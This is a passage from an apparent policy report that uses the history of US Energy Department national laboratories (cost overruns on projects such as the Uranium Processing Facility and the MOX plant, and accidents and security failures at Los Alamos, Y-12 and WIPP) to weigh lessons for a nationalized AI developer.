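The project suited the laboratories. Its goal could be stated years in advance, and it needed physicists, programmers and manufacturers to work together for a long time. Kothe, who led it for most of its duration, credits stable funding and federal sponsors who interfered little. But he estimates that unnecessary project rules added perhaps 10 percent to its cost and time. Its leaders were mostly unavailable for two or three months before each major review.

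Kothe's other criticism matters more for a nationalized AI developer. The project treated its 2016 statement of purpose as fixed and spent less than 5 percent of its money on AI while AI was transforming computing. Its leaders needed six months to persuade the department to let them start any formal AI work. Kothe calls this a missed opportunity, though he doubts the project should have dropped other work to pursue AI.

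### What the same money might have produced elsewhere

Nobody knows what universities, companies or civil servants would have achieved with the laboratories' budgets. The only government-run laboratory among the 17 works mainly on fossil fuels, so it is a poor comparison for Livermore or Argonne. Much of the favorable evidence comes from people with a stake in the laboratories. The directors' council, for example, claims $388 billion in economic returns on a $12 billion investment in energy technologies. The council says the laboratories "led or contributed to" those technologies, so the figure does not isolate what the laboratories added.

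Outsiders have checked some of the laboratories' results. Other inventors decide whether to cite a laboratory's patents, and TOP500 ranks computers from many countries on the same test. Jaffe and Lerner, whose funding came from a private foundation and Harvard Business School, found a better record than earlier government reviews had. But they also cite a comparison that favors universities. In 1997 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) earned $21.2 million from licenses and 13 of the laboratories combined earned $7.5 million, although MIT's research budget was less than 12 percent of theirs. MIT therefore earned more than 20 times as much license income per research dollar. License income often comes from inventions a decade old, so part of the gap reflects the years before the laboratories could license freely.

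Another reply, which the directors made in 2020, is that no company or university could build and run facilities on the laboratories' scale. This is convincing for plutonium research and probably for the ignition laser, but much less so for computers. Microsoft and the Italian energy company Eni both own machines in the latest top ten, and AI companies run large systems that they do not submit for ranking.

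Supporters of the alternatives have no controlled comparison either. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to abolish the existing laboratories, whose equipment and experienced staff would take years to replace. It is a weaker argument for creating a new laboratory, because a frontier AI developer already has its staff and computers under private management.

Even proof that the laboratories outperform universities would not show that contractor operation was the reason. Livermore changed operators in 2007, while it was building the ignition laser, and the government kept funding the project. Decades of public money for one instrument may have mattered more than who employed the staff, and Congress could give a government-run laboratory the same support.

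## Cost overruns in large construction projects

The fusion laser at Livermore opened more than five years late and cost nearly twice its original construction budget. Other projects at Energy Department sites have gone further over budget, and the department abandoned some of them half built. In January 2026 the department was managing 80 projects of more than $50 million each at its contractor-run laboratories and weapons sites, at a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026).

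### The five critical decisions

A large project needs five approvals, known as *critical decisions*, between the first proposal and the opening of the building.

| Decision | What officials approve | State of the cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The need for a new capability, without specifying a building | Rough guess at a range |
| 1 | One option from several alternatives | Preliminary range |
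| 2 | Scope, cost and completion date | Baseline |
| 3 | Start of construction | Baseline |
| 4 | Completion and move to operations | Final cost |

The *baseline* set at the second decision is the department's commitment to Congress. It includes one allowance, called *management reserve*, for risks that are the contractor's responsibility, and another, called *contingency*, for risks outside the contractor's control, such as new regulations or a smaller budget than expected. NNSA usually makes decisions 2 and 3 together, so it commits to a price and starts building at the same time.

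More expensive projects need approval from more senior officials, and the deputy secretary of energy decides on those of $750 million or more. GAO reports that the Office of Science has let laboratory directors approve the milestones of 20 smaller projects since April 2025, including a $150 million supercomputing project at Berkeley. A director works for the operator, so on these projects the operator approves its own progress. NNSA decided not to do the same because its lawyers advised that only federal officials can legally exercise this authority.

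If a project cannot meet its baseline, officials must cancel it or approve a new baseline. A project with a new baseline is officially on budget again, so GAO measures overruns against the original one. When an NNSA defense project grows beyond 125 percent of its original cost, the agency must notify Congress within 30 days. It then has another 90 days to say whether the project will continue and, if so, to certify that the project is still necessary and has no alternative. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) found that NNSA had not finished setting up a process for sending these notices on time.

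### Who pays when the baseline is wrong

Under cost reimbursement, the government pays for almost all of an overrun, and its main financial penalty for the contractor is withholding some of the fee. That penalty can be small compared with the overrun. The estimated cost of the mixed-oxide plant in South Carolina, which was supposed to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, rose from $4.8 billion in 2007 to $7.7 billion in 2012. GAO's *Plutonium Disposition Program* (2014) reports that NNSA had withheld $45.1 million from the contractor by November 2013. That was close to a third of the contractor's fees but only about 1.6 percent of the cost increase.

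Cost overruns also take money from other programs. In 2023 NNSA took about $200 million from other work for the Uranium Processing Facility, which it is building at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Two years later it suspended a separate uranium project at Y-12 because overruns elsewhere on the site had left a funding gap.

Delays also add costs outside the project itself. Until the new uranium facility opens, Y-12 has to keep using a 1945 building that does not meet modern nuclear safety codes. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) gives the operator's estimate of the extra cost through 2035 as $463 million, which is not included in the new building's overrun.

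### Estimates made before the design

Until 2000 the department required contractors to estimate costs before they had finished even a preliminary design, and it used these estimates as baselines. It then changed its rules to set baselines only after the preliminary design. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2007), officials said this should make estimates more reliable.

The mixed-oxide plant got its baseline that same year, before its design was complete. *DOE Nuclear Agency's Initial OK of MOX Project Violated Standards*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, describes an internal audit that called the design "immature" and found that NNSA officials had been worried about rising costs at the time. Critical components cost an average of 60 percent more than expected. The department later raised its estimate to $17.2 billion. According to GAO's *Department of Energy's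 Contract and Project Management for the National Nuclear Security*, this estimate was sound enough to help persuade the department to end the project in October 2018.

The operator and the sponsoring office both have a reason to accept a low early cost estimate. The operator gets a new facility, and the office gets a project that Congress is more likely to start.

NNSA is now converting the unfinished plant into a factory for plutonium *pits*, the cores of nuclear weapons, and has again relaxed the design rules. The project can set its baseline when the design is 60 percent complete instead of the usual 90 percent, and can start construction before setting one, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). This may save time on simple work such as preparing the site. But the cost estimate has already risen to as much as $25 billion, from a range of $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion.

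### Equipment that nobody had built before

In 1997, the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's laser, had a baseline cost of about $1.2 billion and a planned completion date of 2003. Assembling 192 beams in extremely clean conditions was much harder than the laboratory had expected. In 2000 the department approved a new baseline of about $2.25 billion, and the facility opened in 2009. Its project director told the GAO that difficulties in making the technologies work together were partly to blame.

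At Hanford, where the Department of Energy is building a plant to treat radioactive waste, construction had already started when a subsystem failed to work as expected. The redesign cost about $225 million and took more than a year. In 2007, the GAO recommended that the department consider rating the readiness of each new technology on NASA's nine-point scale. Projects of $750 million or more must now demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions before the department approves their cost and schedule baseline.

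In 2004 NNSA expected the Uranium Processing Facility to replace four old buildings for $1.1 billion. By 2010 the estimate was between $4.2 billion and $6.5 billion, and in June 2012 the agency kept the estimate in that range by leaving much of the work in three of the old buildings. Two months later it found that the planned equipment would not fit in the new building. Raising the roof was expected to add $540 million. NNSA blamed the contractor for failing to manage its subcontractors' designs.

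In March 2018 the project finally got a baseline of $6.5 billion, with completion in December 2025. The department considered it 85 percent likely that this would be enough. In December 2024 it approved a new baseline of $10.35 billion, with completion in January 2032 and full operations two years later. The facility will therefore cost more than nine times the first estimate and do less than NNSA originally planned.

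The breakdown of the latest increase, about $3.85 billion, suggests that management was the main cause. Late equipment deliveries and frequent changes of plan added about $770 million in subcontractor costs. Shared accounts for work such as testing, which reviewers found hard to track, grew by $948 million, though this may overlap with the subcontractor costs. The direct cost of pandemic precautions was only $34 million, less than 1 percent of the increase.

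Even the new estimate may understate the uncertainty. NNSA proposed $10.3 billion, a figure it had a 50 percent chance of meeting, while the department's project management office put the cost at $10.5 billion with 95 percent confidence. That $200 million gap is very small for a project that had just gone almost $4 billion over budget.

### Changing requirements and budgets

Some costs rise because the government changes its requirements. NNSA planned a $370 million training center for the South Carolina pit factory, then decided that the center's equipment should replicate the factory's, and the estimate rose to more than $2 billion. In August 2025 the agency dropped some requirements for the center's *gloveboxes*, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, and officials said this reduced the cost significantly.

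NNSA has divided the work of equipping Los Alamos to make 30 plutonium pits a year into several projects, which in 2021 it expected to cost a total of $2.7 billion to $3.9 billion. By June 2025, three of the projects had baselines, totaling $2.6 billion, and two still had none. The largest of the three, at $1.86 billion, officially had no overrun. But NNSA had adopted a faster plan to reach 30 pits a year by December 2028, which moved urgently needed equipment into that project and less important items into a later one. It expected these changes to raise the cost of both.

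There is still no full cost estimate for pit production. The GAO recommended in January 2023 that NNSA estimate the cost over the program's whole life, but as of September 2025 NNSA had not acted on the recommendation. The estimate for an earlier project, a large plutonium research building at Los Alamos, rose from less than $1 billion in 2005 to as much as $5.8 billion in 2010, and the government eventually canceled the project.

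Unsteady funding can delay a project even when its design has not changed. NNSA stopped work on an explosives plant in Texas in March 2023, requested no fiscal 2024 funding for it, and restarted it in August 2024 after Congress provided money anyway. Officials expected budget pressures to delay completion by about four years, though the estimated cost rose only from $699 million to $721 million.

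### How far the costs rose

The following table divides each project's latest or final cost by an earlier official figure. None of the amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| Project | Earlier figure | Latest or final figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $1.2 billion (1997) | $2.25 billion | 1.9 |
| Uranium Processing Facility, from first estimate | $1.1 billion (2004) | $10.35 billion | 9.4 |
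| Uranium Processing Facility, from baseline | $6.5 billion (2018) | $10.35 billion | 1.6 |
| Mixed-oxide plant | $4.8 billion (2007) | $17.2 billion, canceled | 3.6 |
| South Carolina pit factory | $6.9–11.1 billion (2021) | Up to $25 billion | 2.3–3.6 |
| Los Alamos pits, largest project | $1.86 billion | $1.86 billion, increase expected | 1.0 |
| Spallation Neutron Source | $1.33 billion (1998) | $1.41 billion | 1.06 |

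The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured against. The $1.1 billion figure for NNSA's uranium facility was never a baseline, but Congress and the agency relied on early figures like it when they decided to pursue the project. The $3.5 billion often given for the Livermore laser includes research and other costs outside the construction project.

### Projects that stayed close to plan

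The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge fires protons at a mercury target to release neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. Six national laboratories designed and built its parts, which was a risky arrangement. The project had management trouble early on and got a new director in 1999. It finished in 2006, less than a year later than first planned and about 6 percent over its 1998 cost estimate.

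The builders had some advantages over those working on weapons plants. They knew how to build accelerators, and they did not have to process plutonium or enriched uranium. The Office of Science also had independent experts review its projects frequently. In 2008 the GAO credited these reviews with helping the office catch problems before they affected cost or schedule.

The uranium project's contractor prepared the site and built an electrical substation for less than estimated, under the same type of contract and the same federal overseers as the main building. This suggests that cost overruns depend heavily on how difficult the work is. GAO's *High-Risk Series* notes that most of the small construction projects NNSA funded between 2019 and 2023 also met their cost targets or were expected to.

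### The high-risk list

In 1990, the GAO added the Energy Department's contract management to its list of federal programs that are especially exposed to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. Of 80 major projects that the department ran between 1980 and 1996, it canceled 31 after spending more than $10 billion on them and completed only 15, most of them late and over budget. The other 34 were still under way and also running late or over budget.

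In 2009 the GAO removed the Office of Science from its High-Risk List because the office's projects had improved, but kept NNSA and the nuclear cleanup office on it. In 2013 it also removed those two offices' smaller projects, leaving their contracts and their projects of $750 million or more.

Both offices were still on the list in February 2025. To leave it, an agency has to satisfy the GAO on leadership, capacity, planning, monitoring and results. NNSA fully met only the leadership test. The cleanup office met three of the five, and the GAO said it might be able to remove the office once the office dealt with problems such as staff shortages. The department had yet to carry out 179 of the GAO's recommendations.

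NNSA's results have since worsened. GAO reported in February 2026 that, as of June 2025, the 16 major NNSA projects with baselines were together $4.8 billion over them, up from $2.1 billion in 2023. Their delays totaled 30 years, up from 9 in 2023. The 30-year total counts the uranium facility's six-year delay twice, once for each of its two main buildings.

The $4.8 billion overrun is 34 percent of the projects' combined baselines. Without the two uranium buildings, the overrun falls to about 12 percent. But several of the remaining projects had just started reporting results or were about to have their baselines revised, so that figure will probably rise. NNSA's target is to finish 90 percent of its projects within 10 percent of their baselines, and only 7 of the 16 were within that limit.

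The department may now be weakening one of the checks that helped the Office of Science leave the list. The energy secretary's 2025 limits on independent reviews could affect 66 of the 80 current projects. Officials said fewer reviews would let them concentrate on projects in trouble, but the GAO warned that they might discover problems later than they otherwise would. As of March 2026, the formal revision of the rules was on hold, although some offices had begun making changes.

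### The operator's share and the sponsor's share

The department and its contractors both contributed to most of the overruns. In its 2007 review of 12 projects, the GAO found that nine were late or over budget. Weak oversight by the department contributed to all nine, and poor management by contractors contributed to eight. The GAO did not determine how much of the extra cost each had caused.

Operators are most clearly at fault when they conceal problems or fail to see them coming. In June 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said the Livermore laser was on time and within budget, but he learned of the overrun only later that year. The uranium facility's contractor gave notice of large cost increases in July 2022, three months after the department submitted its budget request. By April 2021 the contractor had used 90 percent of a management reserve meant to last until late 2025, which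 made the gap between planned and actual costs look smaller.

That contractor, Consolidated Nuclear Security, had taken over Y-12 in 2014, after a different operator had failed to make the equipment fit, but the change of operator did not solve the project's problems.

The sponsor decides when a design is ready, and it approved the mixed-oxide plant too soon. Federal auditors blamed inexperience at the department and NNSA for the plant's overrun and 32-year delay, according to ENR's *Halted DOE Plant Prompts Project Management Scrutiny*. At Y-12, the department's reviewers found that the local federal office did not hold the contractor to its own procedures for tracking costs. GAO reported that the department's project management office lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025, so expertise may now be even scarcer.

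Large projects that aren't run by contractor-operated laboratories also go over budget. The James Webb Space Telescope, which civil servants at NASA managed with an industrial contractor, had a cost baseline of about $5 billion in 2009 and ended up costing almost $10 billion. In Georgia, a group of utilities led by an investor-owned company expected two new reactors at the Vogtle power plant to cost about $14 billion. The reactors cost more than $30 billion and started up seven years late.

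A Finnish utility bought the Olkiluoto 3 reactor for a fixed price of about €3 billion. The cost reached roughly €11 billion, and the reactor entered regular service 14 years late. Its French builder, Areva, lost so much money that the French state had to rescue it. The fixed price changed who first paid for the overrun but did not reduce the cost of building the reactor.

These cases show that overruns of this size can happen under civil servants, private owners and fixed-price contracts, but because the cases are notorious, they cannot show whether contractor-operated sites have overruns more often than others. Within the Energy Department, the Office of Science and NNSA both use contractors to run their laboratories, but their construction records are very different. The type of work, how complete the design is when officials set a baseline, and whether the sponsor can recognize a bad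 estimate are more likely causes than contractor operation. Cost reimbursement probably makes overruns worse, because the contractor loses little when costs rise.

A nationalized AI laboratory would mostly need data centers, which companies already know how to build. These data centers have more in common with the substation at Y-12 than with the uranium building, unless the government keeps changing their security requirements during construction. NNSA also buys its supercomputers under separate rules that let it postpone some technical decisions. That flexibility would be useful for AI chips, which become outdated much faster than the department can build a weapons plant.

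## Accidents and security failures

The laboratories' worst failures have injured workers, contaminated a nuclear waste repository and exposed classified information. Los Alamos has had the most serious ones. It has also had three operators since 2004, so its record gives some idea of what changing contractors can fix.

### The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On July 16 the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, suspended all but the most critical work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that, according to laboratory officials, employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened.

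Los Alamos had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. A 2001 report to its management had found that employees saw safety and security requirements as an obstacle to their research, and officials did not think a shortage of rules was causing the incidents. The manager of NNSA's local office, who arrived in April 2004, considered the laboratory ten years behind other Energy Department sites in safety practices. The manager had discussed smaller shutdowns with the laboratory, but they had not agreed on a plan by July.

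To restart work, officials sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | Almost all resumed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | February 2005 |

Some explosive tests continued under special supervision and did not return to normal operation until May 2005. Reviewers found 430 problems that staff had to correct before restarting work and 3,047 that they could correct afterward.

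Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. Employees had not recorded the hours they spent on the shutdown, so the laboratory used a formula that left out much of the administrative cost. Including it would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about $155 million. NNSA overstated the total because it counted a whole unit as idle until the unit's last activity resumed.

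Los Alamos met nearly all its major delivery dates for nuclear weapons, partly by dropping less important tests and leaving less time to analyze data. Sandia could not make 300 neutron generators, which help start a weapon's chain reaction, because Los Alamos could not supply a component. Some international nuclear inspectors went to work without training that Los Alamos had planned to give them.

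The government paid most of the cost of the shutdown. NNSA decided that the contract allowed the laboratory to stop work for safety, and challenged only $14.3 million of the costs. It also cut the University of California's fee to $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released*. If the university had lost the whole disputed amount, that and the fee cut would have totaled $20.1 million, or between 5 and 17 percent of the shutdown's estimated cost. The laboratory fired two people, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

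SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) reports that the disks reported missing had never existed. The lab did have safety problems, and the shutdown did not end them. In March 2005, several employees breathed in radioactive particles after taking off their protective equipment in a contaminated area. That June, an employee inhaled acid fumes, went to the hospital and did not tell managers for seven weeks.

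### Plutonium work halted from 2013

A *criticality accident* is an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction that begins when too much plutonium or enriched uranium comes together. It produces a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby. To prevent one, specialists calculate how much material can safely be in each place, what shape it can be in, and how far apart the pieces must be. They also account for water and workers' bodies, which can reflect neutrons back into the material.

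In 2005 NNSA found that the Los Alamos criticality program relied too heavily on individual experts and did not meet federal requirements. The next year, the laboratory's new operator planned to bring the formal safety evaluations for all its operations up to standard. When two staff members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviewed the program in May 2013, 135 of 513 operations still had no evaluation. *Criticality Safety at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Kupferer and McComb, 2013) also reports that workers seldom used written procedures and that some procedures could not be followed as written.

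The laboratory had already received a serious warning in 2011, when technicians placed eight plutonium rods close together to photograph them. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* reports that this nearly started a chain reaction, and that engineers who had urged the laboratory to take more precautions left afterward. By mid-2013 the laboratory had two full-time and two part-time criticality analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors, though it had calculated that it needed 17 analysts.

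The laboratory had 15 criticality infractions in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012. Outside inspectors found six of them. Some of the increase may have come from closer inspection, but Kupferer and McComb suspected that the effects of training given after the 2011 incident were wearing off.

In June 2013 four federal safety experts took their concerns to Neile Miller, NNSA's acting head. She called Charles McMillan, the director of Los Alamos, and recommended stopping the laboratory's plutonium work. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017), McMillan had thought the laboratory could fix the problems while the work continued, but he halted it within a day. By then NNSA had known for eight years that the program broke its rules, but nobody had made the laboratory fix the problem.

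The laboratory missed 29 planned tests of plutonium cores from existing warheads over about four years, although McMillan had told staff that a pause of less than a year would not significantly affect their work. NNSA's head announced in March 2017 that all plutonium activities had resumed, but in June federal officials still had not approved some work with plutonium liquids. An internal laboratory estimate put lost productivity at more than $1 million a day. At that rate, three years would cost about $1.1 billion, though some work restarted during the period and much of the loss was the value of idle staff and equipment, not extra spending.

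In February 2017 the laboratory had 10 of the 27 criticality engineers it needed. The shortage was hard to fix because an engineer needs a year and a half to qualify and up to five years to become proficient. McMillan remained director until the end of 2017. For fiscal 2016, NNSA paid the operator $10.7 million of a possible $14.4 million in the fee category that included work on plutonium cores, partly because it thought the laboratory had made good progress toward restarting.

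### The waste drum that burst underground

On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository about half a mile underground in southern New Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *Mix of cat litter, salts blamed for accident at nuclear waste storage* (2015) reports that the release contaminated 21 workers at a low level. The drum contained nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing, a neutralizing agent and organic cat litter, which staff had added to absorb liquid. Nitrates help other materials burn, and the litter was fuel. A federal technical team could not establish the cause with certainty but concluded that a reaction inside the drum had produced enough heat to force off the lid.

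Los Alamos should have used a mineral absorbent, but its written procedure called for an organic one, and the people who approved the procedure did not recognize the danger. The repository relied on Los Alamos to certify the contents of each drum, so its own checks did not catch the mistake. The Department of Energy's accident investigators concluded that a proper technical review at the laboratory could have prevented the release.

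The laboratory was also working toward a 2014 deadline to ship drums that were stored above ground. The department had agreed to make this a priority after a wildfire came within miles of the drums in 2011. The effort to remove the fire hazard may have rushed the work that created a new hazard.

The accident closed the repository for more than two years and cost the government over $1 billion, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The department also agreed to pay for about $74 million of road, water and other projects in New Mexico to settle the state's claims. CBRNE Central reports that federal officials cited the operators of both Los Alamos and the repository for safety violations. The Los Alamos operator lost most of its fee for the year and eventually its contract.

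Los Alamos still has not shipped all its old waste. New Mexico fined the department nearly $16 million in February 2026 for not prioritizing the work, according to Nuclear News' *New Mexico holds DOE’s feet to fire in removal of LANL waste* (2026). On December 4 the state ordered the department to remove the remaining 2,600 drums by the end of 2031 and moved to revoke the repository's hazardous waste permit. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose* (2026) adds that the repository will stay open while the state drafts a new permit. A laboratory contractor had just reported a record 89 shipments in fiscal 2026, more than double the previous year's total.

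### The safety record under Triad

Triad, which has run Los Alamos since 2018, has had some of the same problems as the operators before it. *Triad Hit By DOE With Preliminary Notice Of Violation* (O'Neill, 2023) reports that NNSA cited it in May 2023 for five violations linked to four events at the plutonium facility in 2021. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Triad National Security, LLC* (2025) announced a further investigation into several cases in which workers in the plutonium area were contaminated between August 2023 and June 2025.

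On June 15, 2026, a fire broke out in a glovebox at Los Alamos National Laboratory's plutonium facility during a furnace test with nonnuclear material (Nuclear News, *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion*, 2026). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board counted it as the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023 (Horwath, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, 2026). Most of the facility's gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression that department standards specify. In about 2017, managers approved using detailed fire hazard evaluations to justify other protections instead. But the board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) describes changes to glovebox operations that had not been properly evaluated.

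In May 2026, staff discovered a problem with stored containers that had lasted about two months because earlier inspections had not counted the full volume of one container and had missed another. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), the proposed remedies included making criticality safety notices easier to read. Kupferer and McComb had already criticized unclear notices at the plutonium facility in 2013.

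Workers did respond well to another problem in February 2026, when they found plutonium fragments left under a cutting tool after a container suddenly lost pressure two months earlier. They stopped work, reported the discovery and secured the material, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026).

The department's enforcement office has dealt with three more cases since July 2026. In one letter, the office criticized how Triad excluded sealed radioactive sources from its hazard calculations (Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026)). The letter followed the discovery in May 2024 that plutonium had escaped from such a source and contaminated staff. Another letter concerned a worker injured in an operation with a lifting vehicle (Department of Energy's *Enforcement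 Letter, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026)). In August the office opened an investigation into an electrical injury (Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Triad National Security, LLC* (2026)). These cases don't prove that the laboratory has become more dangerous, because plutonium work has been growing and the number of enforcement actions depends partly on which cases officials pursue.

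Outside oversight has weakened in the meantime. In January 2026 the safety board complained only that the department was slow to answer its information requests. Over the next six months the department refused eight requests, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*, and stopped letting the board's staff attend some NNSA safety meetings. Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) reports that the board told Congress it was worried that its access was being restricted while production was rising and rules were changing. The board has also lacked a quorum (Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*). Independent inspectors at a nationalized AI laboratory could lose access in the same way unless the law gave them a way to enforce it.

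### Wen Ho Lee and the creation of NNSA

In the mid-1990s, American officials came to believe that China had obtained secret information about the W88, a warhead designed at Los Alamos. They suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on weapons codes there. In 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department that the investigation did not require Lee to keep his access to secrets, but Lee kept it until December 1998.

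The laboratory dismissed Lee in March 1999. Investigators then discovered that he had copied nuclear weapons codes onto an unsecured computer network and portable tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offenses but not with espionage, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information. The judge apologized to him for the conditions of his detention and said the government had misled the court.

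In this case, the laboratory and the department failed to notice a large transfer of secret files. Separately, investigators focused on one suspect without establishing that the W88 information came from Los Alamos.

In June 1999 a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The report found that the laboratories had little regard for security, but it put much of the blame on the Department of Energy, where too many offices could give the laboratories orders and nobody was clearly responsible for the result. The panel thought the department could not reform itself and recommended moving the weapons work to a semi-autonomous or fully independent agency.

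Congress chose the first option, and NNSA began work in March 2000. Its administrator reports to the energy secretary, but other department officials may not give orders to its staff. The law left the laboratories' contractors in place. Congress had judged the main problem to be the government's own organization and tried to fix it by adding a layer inside the department. The Augustine–Mies panel concluded in 2014 that this had not worked, partly because the rest of the department still duplicated much of NNSA's oversight.

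### Missing disks and stolen documents, 2000 to 2006

The new agency soon had its own security failure. In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff found that two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information were missing from a vault. The drives belonged to a team that responds to nuclear emergencies. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell the department. Searchers found the drives behind a photocopier in June, and investigators never established who had put them there.

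More reports of missing disks followed in 2003 and 2004. Los Alamos had more than 80,000 removable disks and drives holding classified data, which made an accurate inventory difficult. GAO reported that by March 2005 the laboratory had cut the number to about 20,000 and put them in 20 guarded libraries.

In October 2006, police answering a call at a Los Alamos mobile home found classified documents from the laboratory. A subcontractor's employee had taken them home while scanning old records. The private company that replaced the University of California had been running the laboratory for less than five months. The laboratory tightly controlled its registered disks, but this did not stop someone with legitimate access from making new copies while the originals stayed in the vault. AI model weights would raise the same problem because they can also be copied.

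This time Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman dismissed NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, in January 2007. The department later proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California, which had set up many of the arrangements, and $300,000 for the new company. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* linked these incidents to the laboratory's longer history of failing to account for and control classified information.

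### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the building at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee that stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium. They painted slogans on its outer wall and waited for guards. They did not get inside, but they showed that the plant's security could fail against unarmed intruders who were not especially well prepared.

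The department's inspector general found that broken security equipment had gone unrepaired for months and that guards had become used to false alarms. One contractor ran the plant and maintained the equipment, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials on the site knew about the repair backlog, but some told the inspector general they had not intervened because NNSA's policy of relying on contractors' own assurance systems seemed to rule it out.

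NNSA halted nuclear work at the Y-12 plant for about two weeks. The guard company lost its contract, and NNSA reassigned its own head of security. Y-12 is a factory, but its operator worked under the same kind of contract as the laboratories, so the inspector general's findings are a warning against the government leaving more checking to the operator.

### Foreign recruitment and computer intrusions

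Laboratories also lose knowledge when scientists leave. Strider Technologies, which sells intelligence on foreign competition, identified at least 162 former Los Alamos scientists who went to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research (*The Los Alamos Club*, 2022). Most had been visiting scientists or postdoctoral researchers, and 15 had been permanent staff. Some later worked on subjects with military uses, such as hypersonic missiles and submarines.

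Most of the scientists counted in this figure broke no law, and much of what they had studied was unclassified, so the figure does not measure theft. Strider also counted only those who left, so its study does not show how the loss compares with what foreign scientists contributed at Los Alamos. In 2019 the department banned its employees and contractors from taking part in certain foreign governments' recruitment programs. In 2020 a former Los Alamos scientist received five years' probation for lying about his involvement in one.

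The contractor's role was also limited in several recent computer intrusions. In December 2020 the department found that a compromised update to SolarWinds network software had affected it, along with many other organizations. It said the intruders had reached only business systems. In November 2023 hackers broke into an outside personnel system and stole personal information on about 45,000 current and former employees of Idaho National Laboratory and their relatives. In July 2025 attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter NNSA systems, though the department said very few systems were affected.

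These intrusions reached contractors as well as agencies run by civil servants, because both buy the same commercial software. The public accounts come largely from the victims and do not establish whether the laboratories' classified networks are secure.

### From lapses to rules and back

New restrictions followed many of these failures, and some created new problems. After the Lee case, Congress required polygraph tests for thousands of people with access to nuclear secrets. The National Research Council concluded in 2002 that such tests were too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. In September 2000 two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, reported to the energy secretary that the investigation into the missing hard drives had badly damaged morale and productivity at Los Alamos. They feared that some staff would become less willing to report mistakes.

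One laboratory's lapse can also slow work at the others. In July 2004, after two classified disks seemed to be missing, the department told every site that used such disks to stop using them and count them. The two disks turned out never to have existed. The sites other than Los Alamos reported spending $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore.

People may be more likely to evade a rule that does not fit their work. Kupferer and McComb found that operators at the plutonium facility relied on posted notices instead of written procedures, and that some of the procedures did not match how the operators worked. The notices needed no formal approval and sometimes contained unclear or inconsistent limits. More procedures of the same kind would have given inspectors more violations to record without making the work safer.

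But staff can also ignore good rules. In 1994, the department banned the use of organic cheesecloth to clean up plutonium because it can start a fire. Workers at Los Alamos used it anyway, and in 2003 two of them inhaled plutonium after the cloth reacted with acid and plutonium. The Center for Public Integrity reports that workers at the same facility used cheesecloth again in 2016 to soak up a spill. The rule was simple and had a clear reason, so burdensome regulation does not explain why they broke it.

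In a 2013 study, the National Research Council blamed detailed federal control for growing caution at the weapons laboratories. It also feared a decline in experimental work. The evidence for the full cycle, in which a lapse leads to rules that cause another lapse, comes mainly from interviews and a few cases. A better response to a lapse is to remove the source of the risk where possible. Los Alamos, for example, destroyed three-quarters of its classified disks, so it had far fewer to lose.

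### Failures at government-run sites

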